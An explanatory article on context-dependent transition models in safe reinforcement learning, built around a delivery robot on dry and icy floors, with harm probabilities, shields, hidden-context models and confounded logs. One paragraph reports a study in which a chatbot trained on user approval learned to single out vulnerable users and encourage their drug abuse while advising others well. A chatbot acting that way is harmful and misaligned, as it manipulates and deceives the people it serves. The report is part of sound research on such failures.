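# Context-dependent transition models in safe reinforcement learning

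## Background: decisions, transition models and harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play board games, control robots, cool data centres and recommend medical treatment. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep the chance of harm low, where harm may be a fall, a collision or a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

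How likely an action is to cause harm depends on the circumstances. A speed that suits a dry floor can send a robot sliding on ice, and a dose of insulin that suits one patient can be too much for another. A context-dependent transition model gives separate probabilities of what happens next for each set of circumstances.

### The Markov decision process

Most work in the field describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each step the process is in some state s, a description of the situation at that moment. The agent picks an action a, and the process moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Together, these probabilities form the transition model. Each step also yields a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. "Markov" refers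 to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. An episode is one run of the process, from a starting state to a terminal state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Later rewards often count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

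As an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot follows a route beside an open stairwell, in two stretches. At the start of each stretch, the robot chooses to drive fast or slowly. The process has four states: first stretch, second stretch, delivered and fallen. The last two are terminal. Completing a stretch earns a reward of 2 at the fast speed and 1 at the slow speed. On a dry floor, the robot falls down the stairwell with probability 0.01 per fast stretch and 0.001 per slow stretch, so the transition model contains entries such as P(fallen | first stretch, fast) = 0.01 and P(second stretch | first stretch, fast) = 0.99. Without discounting, always driving fast has an expected return of 0.99 × 2 + 0.99² × 2, or about 3.94, and always driving slowly has one of about 2.00, so an agent that maximises reward alone drives fast.

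If the transition model and rewards are known and there are few enough states to list, a computer can work out the best policy without acting in the environment. The transition model is usually unknown, as Murphy notes, so the agent has to learn from the transitions it experiences.

### Why learning agents cause harm

An agent that learns in the real world finds out what an action does by taking it. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) point out in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that an agent without a model also learns safety by trial and error, so it may break its safety limits early on. On the dry floor, the robot falls on about one fast stretch in a hundred. If it starts with no knowledge, then after about 400 fast stretches and four falls, its estimate of the fall probability still has a standard error of about half its value.

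Many learning algorithms also assume that the agent can get back to any state from any other, as it can in a video game with a restart button. The assumption fails for a robot that falls down a stairwell and cannot climb back up.

One way to discourage harm is to penalise it with a large negative reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that this leaves the resulting probability of harm unknown, whereas the operator of a chemical plant wants to limit the probability of an explosion. They also think it inappropriate to measure the plant's yield and the loss of human lives on one scale. Experiments with robots support the first objection. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set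 height. They compared their constrained method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that only maximises reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as the constrained method on both safety and performance, but the right size of penalty varied greatly with the task, and the designer had no way to know it in advance. In a second task, steering a drone past obstacles, PPO with a penalty achieved a higher return but was less safe, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

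Training in a simulator, or on records of past behaviour, avoids harm while the agent learns, but the simulator or records may not resemble the place where the agent will work. Even a fully trained agent is not guaranteed to be safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that an agent acting on its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action.

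### Two ways to express harm

One way to put harm into the model is to label some states as unsafe and to limit the probability of entering them. The robot has one unsafe state, fallen. Harm probability is the chance of entering an unsafe state within a stated number of steps, given the present state, the action and the circumstances. It also depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a definition has to name the policy that follows the first action. For a fixed policy the calculation works backwards from the end:

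hₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · hₙ₋₁(s′)

Here hₙ(s, a) is the probability of harm within n steps, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term hₙ₋₁(s′) is 1 if s′ is unsafe. Otherwise it is the probability of harm over the remaining steps, which is 0 when none remain. For a robot that drives fast on both dry stretches, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

The probability of harm depends heavily on the horizon n. If the probability of harm is 0.0199 per delivery, the chance of at least one fall over 100 deliveries is 87%. Looking ahead is also necessary because a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation later under the agent's policy, as when a robot is sliding towards the stairs but has not yet fallen. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) includes this possibility in its definitions.

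Harm probability also differs from financial risk, which usually means the spread of possible returns. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible does not necessarily have a more variable return than one that heads for the goal.

The other way to express harm is as a cost, a number that the designer assigns to unsafe outcomes, separate from the reward. A cost budget limits the expected total cost of an episode. Costs are more flexible than labels because they can grade harm by severity. They also add up over time as rewards do, so existing learning methods need little change to handle them. This is one reason why the cost budget is among the most popular of the seven kinds of safety constraint compared in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024).

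The two descriptions are equivalent if the agent incurs a cost of 1 the first time it enters an unsafe state and no cost at any other time. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not, so the expected total cost equals the probability of harm. A budget of 0.05 therefore means a harm probability of at most 0.05 per episode. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for unsafe states that end the episode. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, get the same result with two artificial states. The agent passes once through a state with a cost of 1, then stays permanently in one with no cost. Where the agent can leave an unsafe state and continue, *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) adds a flag to the state that records whether the path so far has been safe,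 so that the cost can be applied only once.

The expected cost no longer equals the harm probability if every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. It is then the average number of unsafe steps, which Wachi and colleagues show is only an upper bound on the harm probability. For example, a drone that enters a forbidden zone in 1% of its flights and stays there for ten steps each time has an expected cost of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.01. Another drone that enters the zone in 10% of its flights and leaves after one step has ten times the harm probability but the same expected cost, so it meets any budget on expected unsafe steps that the first drone meets.

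Discounting breaks the equality in the other direction. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the total cost, so late harm counts for less. Mestres and colleagues calculate how much protection is lost when the budget covers discounted unsafe steps. By their formula, a harm limit that would hold exactly without discounting loosens by a factor of about 1.7 over 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 steps it loosens by a factor of more than 2,000, which leaves no guarantee for any limit a designer would plausibly set.

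They nevertheless trained their robots on a discounted cost per step. A constraint stated as a probability provides only one label per episode, safe or unsafe, and in their experiments that tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal was so sparse. A stated budget is thus often a proxy for the harm probability that the designer cares about, and how good a proxy it is depends on the charging rule and the discount.

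### Context

Context is any feature of the situation, seen or hidden, that changes the transition probabilities and that the agent does not control. Writing c for the context, the transition model becomes P(s′ | s, a, c). For the robot, c is the condition of the floor:

| Action on one stretch | Reward on completion | Fall probability, dry floor | Fall probability, icy floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
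| Slow | 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Over the whole route, the probability of harm from driving fast is 0.0199 on a dry floor and 0.36 on ice. Driving slowly lowers these probabilities to 0.002 and 0.0396. If the operator accepts a harm probability of at most 0.05 per delivery, the robot may drive fast on a dry floor and should drive slowly on ice. How well the robot can apply this rule depends on how much it knows about the context c, which varies from one kind of context to another.

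Some context is part of the observed state. For example, a drone's sensors may report the distance to an obstacle. The drone can change that distance by steering, but it doesn't control the obstacle's position or movement. If the state includes the distance, the ordinary transition model P(s′ | s, a) already accounts for it. The remaining problem is getting enough experience at short distances, which are the dangerous ones, for the agent to learn the transition probabilities there.

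Other context is hidden but fixed for an episode, such as floor friction for a robot without a suitable sensor. Insulin sensitivity, the strength of a patient's response to a given dose, is another example in the diabetes treatment simulator that Kwon, Lamp and Feng built for *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent receives glucose readings, the insulin still active in the body and the record of meals, but not the physiological parameters that differ between patients. Murphy uses the term "contextual MDP" only for this case, where the dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter that stays constant, and classes it as a special kind of partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the true state.

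When the context is hidden, the Markov assumption can fail for the states the agent observes. The same observed state and action can lead to a fall once in a hundred tries in one episode and once in five in the next. But the agent can use its history to infer the context. If the robot's wheels slipped on the first stretch, the floor is probably icy, and the robot has reason to slow down on the second.

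Context can also change during use. A wet floor may freeze overnight, the wind around a drone may pick up, or another aircraft may change course. Mestres and colleagues trained their drone among obstacles, some moving at random and others coming straight towards it. An agent that correctly identifies the context from its first hundred steps may be wrong by the two-hundredth, so it has to give evidence less weight as it ages. How quickly it should do this depends on how fast the world changes.

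### Where safety methods act

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost and a cost budget. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrangian method as the usual way to solve it. This method turns the budget into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The constraint shapes the policy during training. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for cumulative budgets mostly aim to reach the required level of safety once learning has converged, so policies often satisfy the constraint only late in training.

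A risk model is a function learned from data that predicts the probability of harm or the future cost. An early version, from Geibel and Wysotzki, gives the probability that the agent will end in an error state if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. The prediction can prevent harm only if a designer adds a rule that acts on it. For instance, Wagener and colleagues let a cautious backup policy take over when the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds that of the backup by too much.

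A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions whose risk is too high, just before the agent carries them out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, deriving the shield from a formal statement of what the system must never do. A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is too risky. Shields can work during training as well as in use. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) use known transition probabilities to compute a shield that keeps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below a chosen value in both phases. Kwon and colleagues use their shield only after training, as a filter on a finished policy.

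The guarantee of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues depends on the transition probabilities being correct for the place where the agent is acting. A shield that uses only the dry-floor probabilities calculates a 0.0199 probability of harm from driving fast, which is below a limit of 0.05. It will therefore still let the robot drive fast on ice, where the true probability is 0.36.

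## Why the probability of harm varies with context

The condition of the floor is one of several features of a situation that change the outcome of an action. How easily an agent can detect a feature and how long it lasts both affect how misleading an average over contexts can be.

### What changes the probability

An agent has less room for error when it is close to a hazard. Suppose a robot drifts sideways on each step, and the drift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the robot drives 30 centimetres from the edge of a stairwell, it goes over the edge with probability 0.001 per step. At 20 centimetres the probability is 0.02, and at 10 centimetres it is 0.16. The drift is the same at all three distances, but moving from 30 to 10 centimetres multiplies the risk by more than a hundred. With some hazards, the agent also becomes more likely to slip towards the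 hazard as it approaches. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes two test environments with this property.

Physical parameters such as friction, mass and wind change how a body responds to a command. A vehicle that brakes from speed v on a level floor slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 2 metres per second, it stops within 0.3 metres on a dry floor with μ = 0.7, but needs about 2 metres on ice with μ = 0.1. If a staircase begins one metre ahead, the vehicle can therefore stop in time on the dry floor but will slide over the edge on ice.

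It is hard to guess which parameters matter. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, then varied one property at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value without informing the agent. Changing the range of starting angles made almost no difference, but changing gravity or the pendulum's length often ruined the agent's performance. Lowering the maximum speed did too, but only below about 0.7 times its normal value, where performance dropped abruptly. They measured reward rather than harm, but the probability of a fall can have the same kind of threshold.

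The behaviour of others also changes the transition probabilities. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, simulates a car merging onto a motorway while the surrounding traffic switches between regimes that differ in density, speed and aggressiveness. The same manoeuvre from the same position can take the car into a gap under one regime and cause a collision under another, because the other drivers react differently.

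People also respond differently to the same action, as patients do to the same dose of insulin. *The interaction between frailty and patient characteristics* reports that, compared with non-frail patients, hospital patients with mild frailty had 2.6 times the risk of an adverse event and those with moderate frailty had 3.8 times the risk. Frail patients may also receive different treatment, which could explain part of the difference.

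Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, kept the action fixed and varied the user. They collected chatbots' answers to questions about health and money and had another language model rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a detailed profile. Answers that scored 5 for the generic user scored 3 for highly vulnerable users. They did not check the ratings against a large set of human judgements, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

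A policy that can tell people apart may direct its harm at a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot on the approval of simulated users. Some of these users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. If every conversation with this 2% were harmful, the average rate of harm across all users would still be only 2%.

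### An average over dry and icy floors

The robot shows how such an average interacts with a safety limit. It now works in a longer corridor, where it chooses its speed at every step, and a step lasts about a second. A fall still ends the episode. Floors are icy in 10% of episodes, and the robot has no sensor for ice. The fall probabilities are now per step and replace the earlier figures per stretch:

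| Action | Dry floor (90% of episodes) | Icy floor (10% of episodes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
| Slow | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.00038 |

A context-blind model gives a single averaged probability of harm where the true probability differs by context. If the floor is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1, and driving fast causes harm with probability 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.05 on ice, the model gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. This is below an operator's limit of 0.01 per step, so driving fast is allowed on both surfaces. That is the right decision on a dry floor, where the true probability is a tenth of the limit, but the wrong one on ice, where it is five times the limit.

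A limit on the average probability of harm allows more harm in rarer contexts. If a context occurs with probability w and all other contexts are harmless, its harm probability can reach 0.01/w before the average exceeds 0.01. This allows a fall probability of 0.1 per step on a floor that the robot meets in 10% of episodes, and a certain fall on the first step on a floor that it meets in 1% of episodes.

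Lowering the limit on the average probability of harm to 0.005 doesn't solve the problem. It would rule out fast driving on ice, but also on dry floors, where fast driving meets that limit. The floor is dry in 90% of episodes.

### How long the risk lasts

Many papers, including *Observations Meet Actions* (2025), assume a hidden context that stays fixed for a whole episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this assumption is too simple. When a robot steps off a paved path onto grass, for example, friction changes suddenly and then stays roughly constant until the surface changes again. Other contexts change gradually, such as the friction in a robot's joints as the parts wear. Contexts can also change quickly and often. In Tomashevskiy's main experiment, traffic has only a 50% chance of staying in the same regime from one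 step to the next.

How long a context lasts affects the total risk even if the average risk per step stays the same. Suppose the robot drives fast for 20 steps. If each step independently had a 10% chance of ice, the robot would fall with probability 0.0059 on each step, and its probability of falling at some point would be 1 − (1 − 0.0059)²⁰, or 11.2%. A context-blind model gives this answer because it applies the same 0.0059 at every step.

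In the example, however, the floor stays the same throughout an episode. The robot then falls in 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2.0% of dry episodes and in 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64.2% of icy ones. Overall, it falls in 8.2% of episodes. Over longer runs the gap widens:

| Fast steps on one floor | Falls, dry | Falls, icy | Falls, overall | Context-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 64.2% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
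| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% | 18.5% | 44.7% |

The prediction is too high because the robot can fall only once per episode. On ice, much of the risk is redundant because a robot that has fallen at step 5 can't fall again at step 12. The context-blind model spreads the same risk evenly over all episodes, so it predicts falls in more of them.

The result is general. Let p(c) be the harm probability per step in context c, and let p̄ be its average over contexts. If the context stays fixed for n steps and the agent repeats the same action, it avoids harm with probability (1 − p(c))ⁿ. The true harm probability and the context-blind prediction are then:

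true: 1 − E[(1 − p(c))ⁿ]

context-blind: 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

Here E stands for the average over contexts. For x between 0 and 1, the function xⁿ is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so E[(1 − p(c))ⁿ] ≥ (1 − p̄)ⁿ. The true harm probability therefore never exceeds the prediction. The two are equal if n = 1 or if p(c) is the same in every context. For two steps, the difference equals the variance of p(c).

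The model's overestimate provides a margin of safety only for the total across all episodes. About 78% of the robot's falls happen in the 10% of episodes with ice, where the model predicts an 11.2% chance of falling and the true figure is 64.2%. On dry floors, the prediction is more than five times too high. An operator who relied on the model would be too cautious on dry floors and take far too much risk on icy ones.

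The inequality applies to the chance of at least one fall. If the robot could get up and continue, the expected number of falls in 20 fast steps would be 20 × 0.0059 = 0.118, no matter how long each floor lasted.

### What survival teaches

Just as slipping wheels suggest ice, 20 fast steps without a fall suggest a dry floor, provided that the floor stays the same. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of ice:

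P(ice | 20 safe fast steps) = (0.1 × 0.95²⁰) / (0.1 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.9 × 0.999²⁰) ≈ 0.039

The chance of ice has dropped from 10% to 3.9%. This lowers the average probability of falling on the next fast step from 0.0059 to 0.0029, although the probability of falling on each floor has not changed.

Medical statisticians know this effect from survival studies. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe an imaginary trial in which an unknown gene gives half the patients a constant death rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the other half 0.1, so the overall rate starts at 0.3. By time 5, the high-risk half makes up only 12% of the survivors who didn't receive the new treatment, and the death rate in that group has dropped to about 0.15. A doctor who didn't know about the gene might conclude that patients become healthier with time.

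How much the robot learns about the floor depends on how fast it drives. After 20 safe steps at the slow speed, the chance of ice is still 9.7%, because a slow robot would probably have stayed upright on either floor. Fast driving is much more informative, but if the floor is icy, the robot has a 64.2% chance of falling during the test. A sensor, or a harmless test such as briefly spinning the wheels, would avoid this trade-off.

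Survival also distorts averages taken from logs. In episodes of up to 20 fast steps, the robot completes 19.8 steps on average on a dry floor but only 12.8 on ice, because falls cut the icy episodes short. Dividing all falls by all steps therefore gives a rate of 0.0043 per step, which is lower than the true first-step probability of 0.0059. This rate correctly predicts a fall in 8.2% of 20-step episodes, but for 100 steps it predicts 35% when the true figure is 18.5%. A context-blind model can therefore pass a test on episodes of the same length as its training data and still be wrong about shorter or longer ones.

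### Who gathered the data

The average of 0.0059 also assumes that the robot drives fast regardless of the floor, but logs often come from drivers who adjust their speed to it. Suppose a human operator can see the ice and drives slowly in every icy episode and fast in 95% of dry ones. The log records speeds and falls, but not floors. All the fast steps were on dry floors, so the logged fall rate for fast driving is 0.001, about a sixth of the true average. Most of the slow steps were on ice, and the fall rate across all slow steps is 0.0014. Slow driving therefore looks more dangerous than fast driving in the log, although it is safer on both icy and dry floors.

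Two formulas show where the error comes from:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, c) · P(c)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, c) · P(c | s, a)

Both sums run over the contexts c. The notation do(a), from causal inference, means that the agent takes action a whatever the context is. An agent that can't observe the context needs the probability in the upper formula, but the log gives the one in the lower formula, which weights each context by how often it accompanied the action. If the person who produced the log chose actions by context, these weights differ from P(c) and the estimate is biased. A hidden variable that influences both the action and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) points out that with such a confounder, the log does not in general determine the transition probabilities at any sample size.

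Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*, simulated a robot crossing a grid of 25 cells towards one of two goals, worth 10 and 5 points. At one cell on the way to the larger prize, the command "up" succeeds with probability 0.7 in a favourable context and 0.05 in an unfavourable one. The favourable context occurs in 20% of episodes, so a robot that can't observe the context succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. The logged data came from a demonstrator that could observe the context. At this cell it chose "up" 70% of the time in the favourable context and 10% of the time in the other, so 64% of the recorded attempts were in the favourable context and the success rate in the log was 0.46.

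A planner that used the figures from the log overestimated its chance of reaching the larger prize. It predicted a higher return than the best policy could achieve, but its actual return was far lower than the best policy's. For a second cell, Zhang and Zavlanos list a logged success rate of 0.55 and a true rate of 0.72. The demonstrator policy they describe would give a logged rate of about 0.79, so it is unclear whether the logged rate is too high or too low.

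Zhang and Zavlanos then calculated bounds on the probability that "up" succeeds, using the log without the context. The demonstrator chose "up" in 22% of its visits to the first cell, and the command succeeded in 10.2% of all visits. In the other 78% of visits, "up" might have failed every time or succeeded every time, so the true probability must lie between 0.102 and 0.102 + 0.78 = 0.882. They compute these causal bounds with an optimisation method, which can narrow them using prior knowledge about other actions. From the bounds they derive limits on the long-term value of each action, and keep the learning robot's estimates within those limits. The robot reached the correct values with much less experience than a standard learner and without the bias. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses bounds on transition probabilities to speed up learning in the real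 environment.

Wide bounds can speed up learning because they exclude some bad estimates early, but they are much less useful for checking a safety limit. In the corridor, the operator drove slowly on 14.5% of steps, and the log contains no evidence of what fast driving would have done on those steps. The causal bounds on the probability that fast driving leads to a fall are therefore about 0.0009 and 0.146. The safety limit of 0.01 lies between them, so the log isn't enough to determine whether fast driving meets the limit.

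The bias can also be hard to notice in a short test. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, simulated an intensive care unit where the doctor knows whether a patient is at high risk but the records omit this. A model fitted directly to the records matched them well one hour ahead, but its errors built up quickly over the nine-hour episode. Their correction uses earlier observations as evidence of the hidden risk. This works only if the risk persists, since earlier observations contain no information about a context that changes at random on every step. The corrected model was more accurate from the second hour onwards, though the policy learned with it earned only about 1.4% more reward.

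### When a context-blind model is adequate

An average is good enough if the differences between contexts are too small to change a decision. With a limit of 0.01 per step, slow driving is acceptable on both floors, so a model that gives only the average of 0.00038 leads to the right decision. The model's error is also small over 20 slow steps, where it predicts a fall in 0.76% of episodes and the true figure is 0.75%. Bartlett and colleagues also note that hidden differences between patients matter less when the event is rare or the differences are modest.

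Whether a difference in harm probability is small depends on the limit the operator sets. If the robot drives slowly for 20 steps, it falls in 0.4% of episodes on dry floors and 3.9% on icy ones. If the operator required a harm probability of at most 1% per episode on every floor, slow driving on ice would exceed the limit, even though the average over all episodes is 0.75%.

A context-blind model is also adequate if the same action is best in every context. Slow driving is safer on both floors, so a robot that only had to avoid falls could ignore the floor and always drive slowly. Benjamins and colleagues prove that, for two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both or the best action differs in at least one state. In their tests, such conflicts reduced performance. They trained one agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths on a moving cart, without telling it the length,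 and compared it with agents that had each trained on a single length. The agent trained on all the lengths completed about 40% fewer episodes.

The robot faces such a conflict if it is rewarded for speed but must keep its probability of falling to at most 0.01 per step on every floor. If it always drives fast, it falls in 8.2% of 20-step episodes. Slowing down only on ice reduces this to 2.2%, and the robot gives up speed in only one episode in ten. Always driving slowly would reduce it to 0.75%, but the robot would lose the extra reward for speed in every episode.

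## How context is written into the transition model

A transition model has to include the floor's condition to distinguish dry floors from icy ones. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in what the agent must observe and how much data they need.

### Adding the context to the state

If the agent can observe the context, the simplest option is to treat the pair (s, c) as the state. With an ice sensor, the robot's state "upright" splits into "upright on a dry floor" and "upright on ice", and the usual methods for MDPs apply. If the context changes independently of what the agent does, the transition model is:

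P(s′, c′ | s, c, a) = P(s′ | s, a, c) · P(c′ | c)

The last factor gives the probability that context c turns into context c′. This form suits contexts that change during an episode, such as traffic.

If the context stays fixed, P(c′ | c) is 1 when c′ = c and 0 otherwise. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the model then splits into separate chains with no transitions between them. For K contexts, S states and A actions, the combined table has (KS)²A entries, while K separate tables have KS²A in total. With ten contexts, at least nine tenths of the combined table is zeros.

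### One model per context

Hallak and colleagues therefore propose the contextual MDP. It consists of sets of contexts, states and actions, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context. The MDPs share states and actions but can differ in their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The robot's contextual MDP contains two MDPs, one with the fall probabilities for dry floors and one with those for ice. The floor determines the fall probabilities at both speeds. Interval MDPs, which give each transition a lower and an upper probability, do not represent such links between transitions.

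If the agent can observe the context and there are only a few possible contexts, it can learn a separate model for each. If the context is hidden, the agent also has to work out which episodes share a context. Hallak and colleagues' algorithm groups past episodes by the similarity of their observed transitions and fits one model to each group. In a new episode, the agent explores for a while, assigns the episode to the closest model, and then follows the best policy for that model.

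The guarantee requires every context to occur in a minimum share of episodes. For every state and action, the outcome probabilities of any two contexts must also differ by at least a set amount, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Episodes must be long enough for these differences to show. In a simulation with five contexts, 100 states and two actions, grouping failed completely for episodes shorter than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000. Adding more episodes did not help when they were too short.

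The robot is far from meeting these conditions. At the slow speed, the fall probabilities on the two floors are 0.0002 and 0.002, so D is only 0.0036. The required episode length grows with 1/D², which is about 77,000 here, but the robot's episodes last 20 steps and contain at most one fall. The robot therefore needs a signal that distinguishes the floors better than falls do.

Hidden contexts can make learning slow even when there are only a few of them. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study the same kind of model, with one of M contexts drawn at random in each episode. They prove that with S states and A actions, an agent in the worst case needs on the order of (SA)ᴹ episodes to find even an approximately optimal policy. For ten states and two actions, (SA)ᴹ is 400 with two contexts and 3.2 million with five. If the contexts' transition probabilities differ enough,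 the number of episodes needed no longer grows exponentially with M.

A hint at the start of each episode, such as a camera image, can help only if it is informative. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023) considers a case where the hint leaves all contexts equally likely in, say, a quarter of episodes. Learning from those episodes alone can take exponentially many attempts.

### A hidden parameter

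Similar contexts have similar effects, so data from floors with friction coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 should help predict what happens at 0.4. Training a separate model for each context makes no use of this similarity. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) describes the context by a few numbers, θ, that the agent cannot observe. The transition model becomes P(s′ | s, a, θ), and a prior distribution over θ gives the probability of each value before the agent has observed anything. θ is drawn from this prior at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next one, and the agent knows when a new task begins.

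In most applications, nobody has an exact formula for how θ affects the transitions, so Doshi-Velez and Konidaris learn one from data. They model the change in each state variable as a weighted sum:

change = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + noise

The functions f₁, f₂ and so on are the same in all contexts, and only the weights differ. Once the agent has learned the functions from earlier tasks, it needs to estimate only a few weights in a new one.

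The assumption of a fixed parameter is easy to relax formally. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the hidden parameter its own transition probabilities. The parameter is a partner's strategy, which the partner may change during an episode.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add safety to the model. Their constrained hidden-parameter MDP has transition probabilities T(s, a, φ) that depend on a hidden parameter φ, a prior over φ, and a cost between 0 and 1 for each transition. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the long-run average cost per step at or below a limit δ:

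lim (1/H) · E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_H | s, φ] ≤ δ

Here Cₜ is the cost at step t, and the number of steps H grows without bound. The agent can't observe φ, so its policy instead uses a summary of recent transitions produced by a neural network called a function encoder.

If the limit applies only to the average over φ, rather than to each value, a policy that drives fast can meet it and still be too risky on ice. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues write the limit for a particular φ, but their training objective averages over the prior, so training alone does not ensure that the policy meets the limit in rare contexts.

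### A belief over contexts

An agent that can't observe the context can keep a belief b(c), the probability of each context given everything it has observed so far. After each transition, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(c) = b(c) · P(s′ | s, a, c) / Σ b(k) · P(s′ | s, a, k)

The sum runs over all contexts k. If the rewards also depend on the context, each term includes the probability of the observed reward.

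Suppose the robot can detect when its wheels slip. One fast step then has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome of a fast step | Dry floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| No slip | 0.979 | 0.65 |
| Slip without a fall | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Fall | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The robot starts with a 10% belief in ice. If its wheels slip on the first fast step, the new belief is:

b′(ice) = (0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.625

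The robot can choose its next action by averaging the transition probabilities over its belief, as *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes. The probability of falling on another fast step is now 0.625 × 0.05 + 0.375 × 0.001 = 0.032, which is above the operator's limit of 0.01. At the slow speed it is 0.0013, so the robot slows down. It has to slow down whenever the probability it assigns to ice exceeds 18%.

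This is still an average over contexts, but the weights now reflect the evidence from the current episode. Before the first step there is no such evidence, so the average is 0.0059, as in the context-blind model, and the robot starts fast on every floor. On ice, it has a 5% chance of falling before it has learned anything.

The belief also depends on the assumption that the floor stays the same. After 20 fast steps without a slip, the robot is almost certain that the floor is dry, and a single slip raises its belief in ice to only about 0.05%. That is correct if the floor can't change, but dangerous if the robot has just reached an icy patch. If the model instead includes a 1% chance that a dry floor turns icy at each step, the same slip raises the belief to about 32%, and the robot slows down.

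To update its belief, the agent needs the transition probabilities for every context. Even with these, finding the best policy is hard because the agent has to consider how each action affects what it will learn. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues note that exact planning with hidden contexts is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### The price of detail

A designer must also decide how finely to divide the contexts. Suppose the operator wants to be 95% confident that the fall probability is below 0.01 per step before permitting a speed. The operator then needs at least 299 steps without a fall, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the model distinguishes five floor conditions, four loads and three levels of tyre wear, there are 60 contexts, and testing them all takes about 18,000 such steps. A combination that accounts for one step in a thousand would take about 300,000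 steps of ordinary driving to test.

Merging contexts reduces the data needed but brings back the averaging. If dry and icy floors share the label "smooth", the model again assigns fast driving a fall probability of 0.0059.

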